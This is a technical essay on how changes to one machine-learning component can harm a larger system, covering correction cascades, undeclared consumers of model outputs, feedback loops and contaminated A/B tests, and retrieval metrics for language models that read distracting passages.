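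Suppose a food-delivery company has a model that predicts delivery times. Its predictions for rural orders are 15 minutes too low half the time and 5 minutes too low the other half, an average error of 10 minutes. A second team trains a correction model, which learns to add 10 minutes to rural orders. The final predictions are 5 minutes too low or 5 minutes too high.

Later the first team builds a much better model, whose rural predictions are only 2 minutes off, too low and too high equally often. The correction still adds 10 minutes, so the final predictions are 8 or 12 minutes too high. The average errors for the four possible combinations are:

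| | With the correction | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| New base model | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

Either change alone doubles the error, although the two together would cut it to 2 minutes. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. The first team's new model fails its A/B test, so the old one stays, which gives the second team good reason to keep the correction. If a third model were built on the second, three teams would have to make changes at the same time. Sculley and colleagues suggest avoiding the cascade, either by adding features to the original model so that it can learn the special cases, or by accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

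Written instructions to a language model can act as corrections too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes an example from the code editor Cursor, whose prompt told the model to be thorough when gathering information. This worked well with older models that needed to be told. GPT-5 gathered plenty of information by default, and on small tasks the same instruction often made it search repeatedly when it could have answered from memory. Cursor's team fixed this by softening the wording.

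Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly warns that instructions that urged earlier models to use their tools may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often. It also says that Claude Fable 5.1 already uses fewer lists and headings than earlier models, so an old instruction to avoid them can remove structure that the content needs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to review old instructions and consider removing them if the model does better without them. None of these guides gives figures for the damage, but a team that tests a new language model with a prompt written to correct the old one may reject a better model for that reason alone.

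### Upstream and downstream error

A correction cascade stops doing harm once the team retrains the correction model. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied the failures that remain after retraining. They call an upgrade a self-defeating improvement if it lowers a component's own error but raises the error of a later model, even after engineers have retrained all the later models. For an upstream model $v$ that feeds a downstream model $w$, they split the downstream error $L$, above the lowest possible error $L^*$, into three parts:

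$$\underbrace{L(w^\dagger,v)-L^*}_{\text{upstream}}+\underbrace{L(w^\dagger_H,v)-L(w^\dagger,v)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(w,v)-L(w^\dagger_H,v)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Here $w^\dagger$ is an ideal downstream model for the outputs of $v$, and $w^\dagger_H$ is the best model of the type the team uses. The upstream error is the error that even an ideal downstream model would make, because the outputs of $v$ lack information it needs. The approximation error arises when the team's type of model is too simple to use those outputs fully, for example because it can only separate classes with a straight line. The estimation error arises because the team has limited training data and may not find the best model of that type. A self-defeating improvement must raise at least one of these three errors.

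When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, part of the upstream error is upstream compatibility error, which arises because one model is not the best partner for the other. Improving one changes which partner would suit it best. Suppose one model estimates cooking time and another estimates driving time, both from the same unreliable record of when the courier left. If the record is 6 minutes late, the cooking estimate is 6 minutes too long, the driving estimate is 6 minutes too short, and the total is right. If better kitchen data then makes the cooking estimate exact, the total becomes 6 minutes too short. Retraining the model that produces the total can't fully repair this, because the cooking estimate no longer contains the matching error. In the voting example, compatibility error rose for the opposite reason. The upgrade made A more like B, so A added less to what B already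 provided.

Wu and colleagues produced a self-defeating improvement in a system for detecting cars. The system's first model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. A fixed formula converts disparity to depth, and a detector looks for cars in the resulting 3D points. The old disparity model was trained to minimise depth error, and the new one to minimise disparity error, which was also the component metric. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. But the detector's average precision (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after retraining. The score for a second detector design also fell, from 33.64 to 32.78, which makes a chance result less likely.

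The metric had favoured accuracy at short distances, but most of the cars were relatively far away. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same disparity error causes about four times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 20. The new model's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. The first detector would have scored 68.06 with perfect disparities, so better depth estimates for the distant cars could have improved its score a lot.

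### Retraining everything downstream

Retraining works when a later model's only problem is that it is still fitted to the old outputs. The delivery company's correction model would learn to add nothing, and the average error would fall to 2 minutes. Retraining helps much less when errors overlap. A majority vote has nothing to retrain, so suppose the team replaces it with a model that learns to combine the three answers. If yes and no are equally common and errors are equally likely for both, the best rule is to follow the new A every time. That gives 85% accuracy, one point above the majority vote but still 4.6 points below the old system.

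| What went wrong | Does retraining cure it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A later model fits the old outputs | Yes | Moving the correction into the first model |
| Errors now coincide, or no longer cancel | Only partly | A component that fails on different cases |
| The component metric rewards the wrong cases | No | A different metric or training goal |
| The later model is too simple | No | A more flexible later model |
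| The later model has too little or unsuitable training data | No | More data, or data closer to the real task |

The pedestrian detector in the same driving system belongs in the last row. Its score fell from 34.42 to 27.64 after retraining, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the disparities had improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier points for distant pedestrians had made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the detector scored 34.20 with the new disparity model and 30.53 with the old one.

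They conclude that the self-defeating improvement had disappeared, which is true for the restricted training data. But the score of 34.20 is no better than the 34.42 that the old disparity model achieved with all the data. With the second detector design, however, the score rose from 43.02 with the old disparities and all the data to 46.14.

Adding models to a learned combination can also make it worse when training data is short. On a general-knowledge test, Turkmen and colleagues' best combination of six models was wrong 14.1% of the time, but combining all 13 models raised the error rate to 17.1%. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 cases for learning how to interpret them.

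Retraining everything is also slow and sometimes impossible. A downstream model can't start training until its upstream models are finished, so a long chain takes a long time to retrain. Wu and colleagues point out that an upstream model may have hundreds or even thousands of dependents, and that some models in a system may belong to cloud providers and be impossible to change. Some models are retrained every few hours, but large language models can't be retrained that often. A model's owners also can't retrain its undeclared consumers, because they don't know those consumers exist.

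Each retrained model also behaves a little differently from its predecessor. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that at least 1.55% of test cases went from right to wrong when only the random seed changed. Anything that uses the retrained model's output therefore gets different inputs and needs testing too.

Training all the components together goes further, because each one then learns from the final error. It might have prevented the loss in car detection, since the disparity model would have learned to give distant points more weight. But the same disparity model also serves the pedestrian detector, so someone still has to decide how much weight each task gets. Many pipelines can't be trained this way. *Optimas* notes that systems built from language models, tools and retrievers usually have steps that the training signal can't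 pass through. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) adds that a jointly trained model is entangled, so changing one part of its behaviour can disturb others in ways that are hard to predict. Joint training can therefore improve the current version but make the next partial upgrade harder.

### Checks before a change

When a later step combines several components, a team should measure how much their errors overlap before replacing one of them. The team runs the old version, the new version and their partner components on the same labelled cases, then counts how often each version fails on the same case as each partner. In the voting example, this check would have shown the number of cases that A and B both got wrong rising from 40 to 150 per 1,000. For a simple vote, the team can also recompute the final result from the stored answers with very little extra work, so it should be able to catch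 the problem before launching the new A.

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues used language models to judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. Upgrading the model that writes the answers could therefore leave a larger share of the remaining errors undetected, if more of them are errors the checker would also make.

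A comparison of averages doesn't show which cases changed. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82% on 1,000 cases, the new model may have fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 120 and broken 100. The second outcome is far more likely to cause errors in a later component that relied on the old answers. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* warns that teams usually judge updates by such averages and overlook new errors that affect downstream systems and users. In the study of structured prediction, the share of newly broken cases could exceed the gain in accuracy, and up to 3 in 10 of the new model's errors were cases the old model had got right. A team can use its existing labels to count fixed and broken cases separately.

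Sculley and colleagues recommend calculating metrics for separate slices of the data. In the driving system, splitting the disparity error by distance would have revealed the problem for cars before anyone retrained a detector. It would have been falsely reassuring about pedestrians, because pedestrian detection got worse even though the disparities within 20 metres had improved. If a team checks many slices, some will stand out by chance, as with Copilot's 18 pairings, so the team should choose the important ones in advance.

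The most informative check is to test the whole pipeline twice, once with the downstream models frozen and once with them retrained. In the frozen trial, the team replaces only the one component. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), an account of twelve months of running such systems, reports that this kind of swap greatly sped up optimisation because it isolates the effect of one change. But a frozen trial tests the new component with downstream models that fit the old one. Such a trial would have ruled out the better delivery-time model, and in the captioning study it produced a worse caption when researchers corrected the object list.

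For the retrained trial, the team also needs a control in which it retrains the downstream models on the old component's outputs. Otherwise it may credit the new component with a gain that came from fresher training data. The control should include any other change made to the training data. If possible, the team should repeat both the trial and the control with several random seeds, since changing the seed alone changes some answers. It should also compare the result with the system now in production, or it could get the same kind of result as the pedestrian experiment and mistake a recovery for a gain.

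If the new component does worse with frozen models but better with retrained ones, the team should launch the component and the retrained models together. It should keep the old versions available as a set, because rolling back only one would recreate the mismatch. If the component does worse in both trials, more retraining is unlikely to help, and the team should look at the metric, the training data and the overlap with other components. If the component does better in both, the team can launch it immediately and retrain later.

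Wu and colleagues also suggest ways to make later upgrades less disruptive, such as calibrating each classifier's outputs or training a new model to preserve the old one's correct answers. They leave testing these ideas to future work. Neither would have helped the car detector, because the new model was less accurate at the distances where most of the cars were.

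## Finding undeclared consumers and feedback loops before a change

A team can only run trials with the downstream models it knows about, so before changing a component it needs a list of everything that uses the component's output. It also needs to trace feedback loops, in which the component influences its own future training data or the behaviour of another system. Their effects can build up over weeks, so a short test may miss them.

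### How a model acquires undeclared consumers

Undeclared consumers usually appear because a model's output is easy to reach. A team writes its scores to a shared table, and an engineer in another department, working to a deadline, reads them into a different system. The engineer doesn't need permission, so the model's owners never hear about it. Sculley and colleagues, writing in 2015, expected this wherever there are no barriers, since engineers naturally use the most convenient signal. Compilers can trace dependencies in ordinary code, but similar tools for data were far less common at the time.

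An input is an unstable data dependency if its behaviour changes over time. The input may come from a model that retrains on new data, or another team may own it and update it at any time. Any consumer can have an unstable dependency, but the input's owners can warn only the teams whose consumers are declared.

Even deleting an output that looks obsolete can harm a model that still relies on it. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers as model inputs during the transition. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products, but a year later someone deletes the code that fills them in. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing a model without each of its inputs and removing those that add little. Removing them also shortens the list of consumers that each input's owner has to consider.

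### Why a correct fix can do harm

Suppose a lender's model estimates every borrower's risk of default at twice its true value. Another team has been using these estimates, without telling anyone, to send every application with an estimate above 0.4 to a human reviewer. The model's owners then discover the error and correct it perfectly.

| Applications | True risk | Expected defaults | Old score | Corrected score |
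|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 700 | 0.05 | 35 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Reviewers saw 300 applications with the old scores, including 110 of the 145 expected defaults. With the corrected scores, only the first 100 applications exceed 0.4, and reviewers catch 50 of the expected defaults.

None of the owners' checks would reveal this. AUC stays the same, and log loss improves enormously, because the old model gave 100 borrowers a 100% chance of default and half of them would not default. Sculley and colleagues recommend monitoring whether predictions match outcomes on average. This check improves too, because the old scores implied 290 defaults and the corrected ones imply 145, exactly the expected number. The reviewers' precision also rises, from 37% to 50%, so the review team might think the change had helped.

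The review team can fix the problem by lowering its threshold to 0.2. In this example it could do so in advance, because no old score lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Real scores are spread more evenly, so the two teams would have to make their changes at the same time. Sculley and colleagues suggest learning thresholds from held-out data instead of setting them by hand, so that they are easier to update when the model changes.

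Consumers that multiply the score or only sort by it would not have this problem, so a list of consumers should record how each one uses the score.

### A ranker that reduced advertising revenue

The list needs to include more than the systems that read a model's output, as a recent case at the delivery company Wolt shows. In *Balancing Trial and Reorder*, Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues (2026) describe a new model for ranking restaurants in Wolt's app. They tested the first version for two weeks in the company's ten largest markets, with half of users on the new ranker. Conversion rose by 0.16%, and the rate at which users ordered from a restaurant for the first time rose by 5.5%. But advertising revenue fell significantly, though they do not report by how much. A later version, which also ranked shops, reduced advertising revenue by 0.43% and left conversion statistically unchanged.

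Kurovski and colleagues explain that the advertising system still used a variant of the old restaurant ranker. They interpret the lost revenue as confirmation that the new ranker works, since it had improved beyond the one used for advertising. This is plausible, because users have less reason to choose an advertised restaurant if the ordinary listings suit them better. But they don't report a test with an updated advertising system, which would show how much of the loss came from the mismatch. They say the launches brought substantial extra order value but give no amounts, so readers can't compare it with the lost advertising revenue.

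The advertising system depended on an older model related to the ranker, so a record of who read the new ranker's output might not have included it. A team should also list systems that use an old copy of its model and systems that compete for the same screen space. Wolt's automatic check on each newly trained ranker wouldn't have caught the problem either, because it measures accuracy on first-time orders and reorders, not effects on advertising. The A/B tests revealed the loss because advertising revenue was one of the metrics.

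### Making the list and controlling changes

The access records for every place that stores the output are a good starting point for finding undeclared consumers. The team can then search the company's code for the names of the tables and fields that hold the output. It should also check what uses each consumer's own output, because a consumer may publish a score that other systems use. Four controls help keep the list of consumers complete or reduce the damage when it isn't.

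| Control | Protection | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Stop new consumers from appearing without the owners' knowledge | Approvals slow people down, and approved users can still pass copies on |
| Lineage records | Show direct and indirect consumers | Someone must label every source and keep the labels current; spreadsheets and exported files escape |
| Versioned outputs | Keep a consumer's inputs stable until it has tested the new version | The old version goes stale, and the owners must run both |
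| Notice of change | Gives consumers time to adjust thresholds or retrain | Launches take longer, and notices only reach declared consumers |

Sculley and colleagues describe a lineage tool at Google that let engineers label data sources and model inputs. Automated checks then confirmed that every dependency had a label, so the tool could trace the full dependency tree. Such a tool makes moving or deleting data much safer, but introducing it takes a lot of work in a company that already has hundreds of unlabelled tables.

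Versioned outputs are the strongest protection for unknown consumers, because those consumers can keep working without changing anything. If the lender published its corrected score under a new name, the review team would still catch 110 defaults, and the access records for the old score would show who was still using it. The owners should set an end date for the old version, or they will be maintaining it for years while it becomes less accurate. A brief planned interruption to the old version can reveal the last few consumers, but this is too risky if one of them might be approving payments or loans.

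For a score with only two or three consumers, access limits and a message to each team are probably enough. If dozens of systems use it, running two versions for a few months is likely to be less trouble than finding out afterwards who needed the old one. In either case, it helps to store each score with the version of the model that produced it and a note on what the number means. Sculley and colleagues criticise passing predictions around as bare numbers, and recommend sending alerts about a failing model directly to all the systems that depend on it.

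### Models supplied by another company

A company that uses another company's model is in the same position as the review team. The supplier knows it has a customer, but may not know that the customer acts on every score above 0.4. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each organisation in such a chain typically sees and controls only its own components. One company may provide a language model, a second may host it, and a third may add filters and its own documents.

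Neumann and Singh illustrate the problem with an imagined chatbot for employees' mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. The employer's database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and the system files a formal report. Each component may do roughly what its owner intended, yet together they turn a moment of stress into a high-priority case. Neumann and Singh argue that separate audits of the components miss this effect, and that testing the whole application shows the result without explaining it. Access to a model's weights only partly helps, because the software around the model may still be closed.

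The customer can't inspect the supplier's lineage records, but it can stay on one version of the model if the supplier allows it, and record the version with every output. It can also run the same stored inputs through the model every day. If the lender's model came from a supplier, this check would show the share of applications above 0.4 falling from 30% to 10% overnight, before anyone knew which borrowers would default. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so staying on one only delays the change. The customer should ask for notice in the contract and have its own tests ready. It should also send all requests through one internal service, so that it knows which of its systems depend on the supplier.

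### Direct feedback loops

A direct feedback loop arises when a model influences its own future training data. Suppose a recommender can show one of two items. Item A has a true click rate of 10% and item B has a true rate of 12%, but the early estimates are 12% for A and 9% for B. A greedy system, which always shows the item with the highest estimate, will show A. As more clicks come in, its estimate for A settles at 10%, which is still higher than 9%, so the system never shows B again.

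Offline accuracy looks excellent because nearly all the stored data come from A, for which the model predicts a click rate of 10% and users click 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the product loses 20 clicks for every 1,000 views. The loop corrects estimates that are too high, because the system shows those items and learns from the result, but it doesn't correct estimates that are too low. Underestimates are quite likely. If B's estimate came from 100 early views and its true rate were 12%, it would get 9 clicks or fewer about 23% of the time.

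Randomised exposure breaks the loop by sometimes showing items that the model would not have chosen. After 1,000 views of B, the standard error of its click rate would be about 1 percentage point, which is usually enough to notice that B is better than A. If B's true rate were only 9%, showing it instead of A would lose about 10 clicks over those views. Testing a million items this way would take a billion views. Bandit algorithms, which balance trying uncertain items against showing those that have done best so far, use views more efficiently. But Sculley and colleagues warn that these algorithms don't necessarily scale to the number of choices in real products. They suggest adding some randomness to an ordinary model, or keeping some data free of the model's influence.

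Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, measured how randomising a threshold for ad placement on Bing affected clicks and revenue. An ad had to reach this minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks, they multiplied the reserves by a random factor, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, on 22 million result pages. Slightly more ads appeared above the results, but neither clicks nor revenue per page differed significantly from those in a control group.

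The random factors also let them estimate what would have happened with other reserves. They gave each page the weight

$$w=\frac{p^*(m)}{p(m)}$$

where $m$ is the factor used on that page, $p$ is its probability density in the experiment and $p^*$ is its density under the proposed setting. The weighted average of clicks then estimates the clicks under that setting. For a reduction of about 18%, the estimates closely matched the results for a separate group of pages with lower reserves. In the case of items A and B, this method would fail with data from the greedy system, because the probability of showing B was zero and the weight would require dividing by it.

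The Bing result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that randomisation always does little harm. Revenue per page is noisy, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed, and changing a cut-off is milder than showing people random items. Bottou and colleagues also randomised each page separately, regardless of who was viewing it, so their experiment can't measure how users or advertisers would change their behaviour if the new reserves became permanent.

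### Hidden feedback loops

In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews. A better product selector might lead more people to click on a product without reading the reviews. The review selector would then train on data with fewer clicks, although the reviews were as good as before. It might start choosing different reviews, which would affect product clicks. Lineage records wouldn't connect these systems because neither reads the other's output. Such loops can also link separate companies, as when two investment firms' prediction models affect each other through share prices.

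To look for hidden loops, a team can list the systems that share a page, a group of users or a budget with its component, then run an A/B test that measures those systems' results as well as the component's. The test would catch an immediate fall in review clicks, but it might miss later effects because the review selector needs time to retrain and people need time to change their habits.

Search engine advertising has several of these loops. Advertisers bid for clicks, and the system scores each ad by multiplying its bid by a model's estimate of the probability of a click. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or go elsewhere, and advertisers adjust their next bids in response to prices and clicks. Each page contributes only a little to these reactions, but Bottou and colleagues say the combined effect becomes measurable after a few weeks.

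They also examine a proposed improvement to Bing's click model. The model estimated the click probability of the second ad on a page without considering the ad above it, so they asked whether to add the top ad's estimated click probability as an input. The table shows how often users clicked the second ad in a sample of 4,000 pages.

| | All pages | Low estimate for second ad | High estimate for second ad |
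|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate for top ad | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High estimate for top ad | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Across all pages, the second ad gets more clicks when the top ad is strong, probably because people making commercial searches click more on every ad. Among pages with similar estimates for the second ad, it gets fewer clicks when the top ad is strong, perhaps because the top ad draws them away. If so, the new input would make the model more accurate and lower its estimates for second ads on commercial searches. More of these ads would then miss the reserve and move to the less visible sidebar. Bottou and colleagues conclude that Bing would probably lose clicks and money by using the more accurate model.

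The reserve plays the same role here as the review team's threshold of 0.4. Bing could adjust it, but the stored data do not show how revenue would then change. The differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance. Bottou and colleagues write, "Making sense out of such data is just too complex!" The example therefore illustrates well how harm could occur, but it does not measure a loss.

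An A/B test could measure how users respond to the new click model, but it would show less about how advertisers respond. The company can divide users at random, but the advertisers in each auction may be bidding for users in both groups. Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to control for both kinds of response. They recommend also measuring signs of future reactions, such as human ratings of ad relevance and estimates of the value that advertisers get beyond what they pay. If revenue rises while these measures fall, the company may be gaining money now at the expense of later revenue.

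### When both arms of an A/B test learn from the same data

An A/B test normally assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users get. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) argues that most tests of machine-learning models on large websites break this assumption. Both models usually write to the same log and then train on all of it. Even a model that doesn't retrain during the test can be affected if its inputs, such as numerical descriptions of items, update with data from both groups.

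To see the effect, consider items A and B again. One group of users gets the greedy system, and the other gets a system that picks an item at random 10% of the time. The exploring system soon discovers that B is better, and because the data are pooled, the greedy system learns this too. The greedy system then shows B every time and gets a click rate of 12%. The exploring system still shows A in 5% of cases, so its rate is

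$$0.95\times 12\%+0.05\times 10\%=11.9\%$$

The greedy system wins the test, although it would have stayed at 10% on its own. The mistake may not be obvious after launch, because the pooled data have already corrected the estimate for B. Problems start when new items arrive and no other system is exploring them.

Jeunen simulated this with 11 items, five learning methods and two million rounds, and repeated the simulation 20 times. With pooled data, greedy methods did very well and two methods that explore more did badly. When each method learned only from its own data, one of those two, Thompson sampling, did best, and the other rose from last place to second. Jeunen deliberately kept the setting simple and warns that the effect may be smaller when the versions are more alike.

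*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) models tests in which the competing systems learn from pooled data. In this model, the test picks the wrong winner when the worse system's flaw is exploring too little, but the right one when its flaw is exploring too much. A greedy system learning only from its own data loses clicks in proportion to the number of rounds, compared with always showing the best item. When it also learns from another system's data, its total loss stays below a constant.

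They also propose checking overall performance while gradually expanding a test. If it falls as the apparent winner gets more users, the winner was probably relying on the other system's exploration. This check adds little work because many companies already expand launches in stages, but seasonal changes between stages could be mistaken for the same effect.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of contamination in a real product. It analysed a test on a large recommender system that assigned whole countries to one version or the other. In the treated countries, the new version recommended more recently published content. People in untreated countries also watched or read more of it, especially in countries where tastes overlapped with those in treated countries. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge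 that their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous, but pooled training data would produce this pattern.

Pooled data can also make a good new system look worse than it is. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the bias as

$$\text{Bias}(\rho)=\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)-\tau^*$$

where $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ is the effect measured when a share $\rho$ of users gets the new system, and $\tau^*$ is the effect of launching it to everyone. When $\rho$ is small, the old system produces most of the training data, and content creators have no reason to adapt to the new one.

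Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming company Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that made no significant difference in two A/B tests but showed a gain after each launch. Changes to ranking models also did consistently better after launch than before. They don't give the size of these gains, and other changes over the same period may have contributed. But the bias they describe is the opposite of the one that favours greedy systems, so a company can't apply the same correction to every test.

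### Isolating data and keeping a holdout

The direct way to prevent contamination is to train each version only on data from its own users. This leaves less training data for each model, which can make both worse, and not necessarily by the same amount. If only 5% of users get the new system, it will have far less data than the old one. Brennan and colleagues describe a fairer design that compares two groups of equal size, each with its own data. Everyone else stays on the old system and is left out of the comparison. In their simulations, isolation reduced the bias, but training on less data could introduce a bias in the opposite direction. Zheng and Zhao add that isolation can be too expensive at scale, since the company must store separate data and train separate models for each test.

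Other methods let the two models share some of the data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighted training, in which a model gives less weight to data that its own version would have been unlikely to collect. Brennan and colleagues point out that the company must estimate how likely each version was to recommend each item, which may be hard. For advertising auctions, *BAFF* (2026) proposes dropping records on which the two models would have ranked ads or set bids very differently. Freezing both models during the test is simpler, but the test then can't show how well they learn.

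Full isolation is most worthwhile when the two versions differ in how much they explore or what kind of content they promote. If both versions show nearly the same items, they will collect similar data, and losing training data may do more harm than the contamination.

A long-running holdout keeps a small group of users on the old system for months after a launch. This can reveal slow reactions, such as users gradually ceasing to click on ads. The comparison is imprecise because the group is small. A 1% holdout has a margin of error about five times as large as an even split of the same users. The company must also maintain the old system and may be giving those users a worse product.

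A holdout doesn't isolate the old system from the new one's effects on everybody else. Advertisers and content creators respond to the system that 99% of users have, and the old model may be training on data from that new system. By Zheng and Zhao's reasoning, the old system is now at a disadvantage, so the holdout may exaggerate the benefit of the launch. A gain in both an early test with a small treatment group and a later holdout is much stronger evidence than a gain in either alone. The company has to choose the holdout group before the full launch, because users who have spent months with the new system may have changed their habits.

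## Choosing a retrieval metric when a language model reads the results

Teams that build a RAG system usually take its retrieval metrics from web search. Researchers designed nDCG and mean reciprocal rank for people, who read a list of results from the top and stop once they have what they need. A good result in tenth place helps them little, and a bad result wastes a few seconds of their time. A language model gets all the passages in one prompt, so it can draw on the tenth as well as the first, but a bad passage can change its answer.

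In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 7B, a small open model, 500 questions, each with one relevant passage among irrelevant ones, and moved the relevant passage down the list. nDCG and mean reciprocal rank fell with every step. The model's accuracy fell towards the middle of the list and recovered near the end, a pattern that researchers call "lost in the middle".

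### Why more passages can make answers worse

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models on the same questions with longer and longer lists of passages. The passages came from either BM25 or e5, a vector-based retriever that did much better on recall, the usual metric (recall@40 was 0.90 for e5 and 0.73 for BM25). With e5, adding passages improved the answers at first, then stopped helping or made them sharply worse. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped slightly. Recall cannot fall as a list gets longer, so a team that used it to set the length would have gone past the best point, and further past it with e5.

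Jin and colleagues combined one passage that contained the answer with varying numbers of irrelevant passages, some chosen at random and others by retrievers of different strength. The stronger the retriever, the more damage its irrelevant passages did. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with those a retriever had picked, probably because a good retriever's mistakes tend to closely resemble the right passage.

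A better retriever can still lead to better answers. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a version of Llama 3 8B only the top two passages for each question. They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with a reference answer. The average was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 with BM25 plus a reranker, and 0.48 with e5. With so few passages, retrieving one that contains the answer probably matters far more than how misleading the wrong passages are.

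Even a passage that human judges label as relevant can do harm. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar had won the most MVP awards in the NBA. Given a relevant passage about a player who had won a record six, but which left out the player's name, it got the answer wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore define the utility of a set of passages as the change it makes to the answer:

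$$U=\text{score with the passages}-\text{score without any passages}$$

They tried five existing methods for predicting how well a search has gone, and none correlated with $U$ by much more than 0.2. (These methods estimate relevance. Human relevance labels might do better.)

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

To score the harm from a single passage, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a language model the question and one passage that doesn't contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model fails to do this:

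$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A passage has a distracting effect of 0.05 if the model, given that passage, assigns a 95% probability to abstaining. The score takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't write an answer.

For example, one question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage gave the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. Amiraz and colleagues added a passage saying that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and the small model Falcon 3B gave that film as its answer. The model answered correctly when the added passage was a less distracting one about Willie Nelson's other film songs.

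Trappolini and colleagues compared weak and hard distractors on six models. Each prompt had one relevant passage and four distractors, which were either all weak (a distracting effect below 0.2) or all hard (above 0.8).

| Model | Accuracy with weak distractors | Accuracy with hard distractors | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% | 5.6 |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% | 7.2 |
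| Llama 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% | 9.1 |

Precision and recall are identical in the two conditions, and so is nDCG if the relevant passage has the same rank. The largest model lost about as much as the others. Amiraz and colleagues found a similar drop with a single hard distractor. Seven models scored between about 6 and 11.5 points lower than with the relevant passage alone, and Llama 70B's drop was at the lower end of that range.

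They also found that irrelevant passages near the top of a retriever's list are more distracting than those lower down, and that the irrelevant passages in the top five are even more distracting after reranking. An irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the reranker score highly is likely to mislead the language model too. So a reranker can move the right passage up but also place more distracting passages around it, and nDCG measures only the improvement in ranking.

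Ranking passages by how much they distract a model tends to give the same order for different models, which suggests that a team could use a cheap model to find the worst ones. It should still set a separate cut-off for each model, because the same passage can score very differently. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.00 with Falcon 3B and 0.04 with Llama 70B.

### A metric that subtracts for distractors

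Trappolini and colleagues build this score into a metric called UDCG, for Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain. Each passage gets a utility $u$, which is the probability that the model does not abstain when given that passage alone. The sign is positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it doesn't. For $k$ passages, let $G$ be the total utility of the relevant passages divided by $k$, and $D$ the total distracting effect of the others divided by $k$. Then

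$$\text{UDCG}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G-\gamma D)}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much distractors count, and 1/3 worked well across the models they tried.

If one of five passages is relevant with a utility of 0.9 and the other four are weak distractors at −0.1 each, $G-\gamma D$ is 0.180 − 0.027 and UDCG is 0.54. If the four are hard distractors at −0.9 each, $G-\gamma D$ is 0.180 − 0.240 and UDCG is 0.49. With $\gamma$ at 1/3, UDCG can only range from about 0.42 to 0.73, so differences look small and the scores are useful mainly for comparison.

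The paper tested whether UDCG predicts correct answers by making ten sets of five passages for each question, drawn from the retriever's top 25. It ranked the sets by result, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and checked how closely each metric reproduced that order. Averaged over six models and five question datasets, the Spearman correlation was 0.54 for nDCG, 0.58 for precision and 0.64 for UDCG. The paper reports that UDCG improves on nDCG by 36%, but its averaged results give an improvement of 18% over nDCG and 11% over precision.

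About a third of the gain over nDCG therefore comes from ignoring the order of the passages, which takes no extra work. A version of UDCG with a learned weight for each position also averaged 0.64. The "lost in the middle" effect occurs in controlled tests, but it seems to matter little with five ordinary passages.

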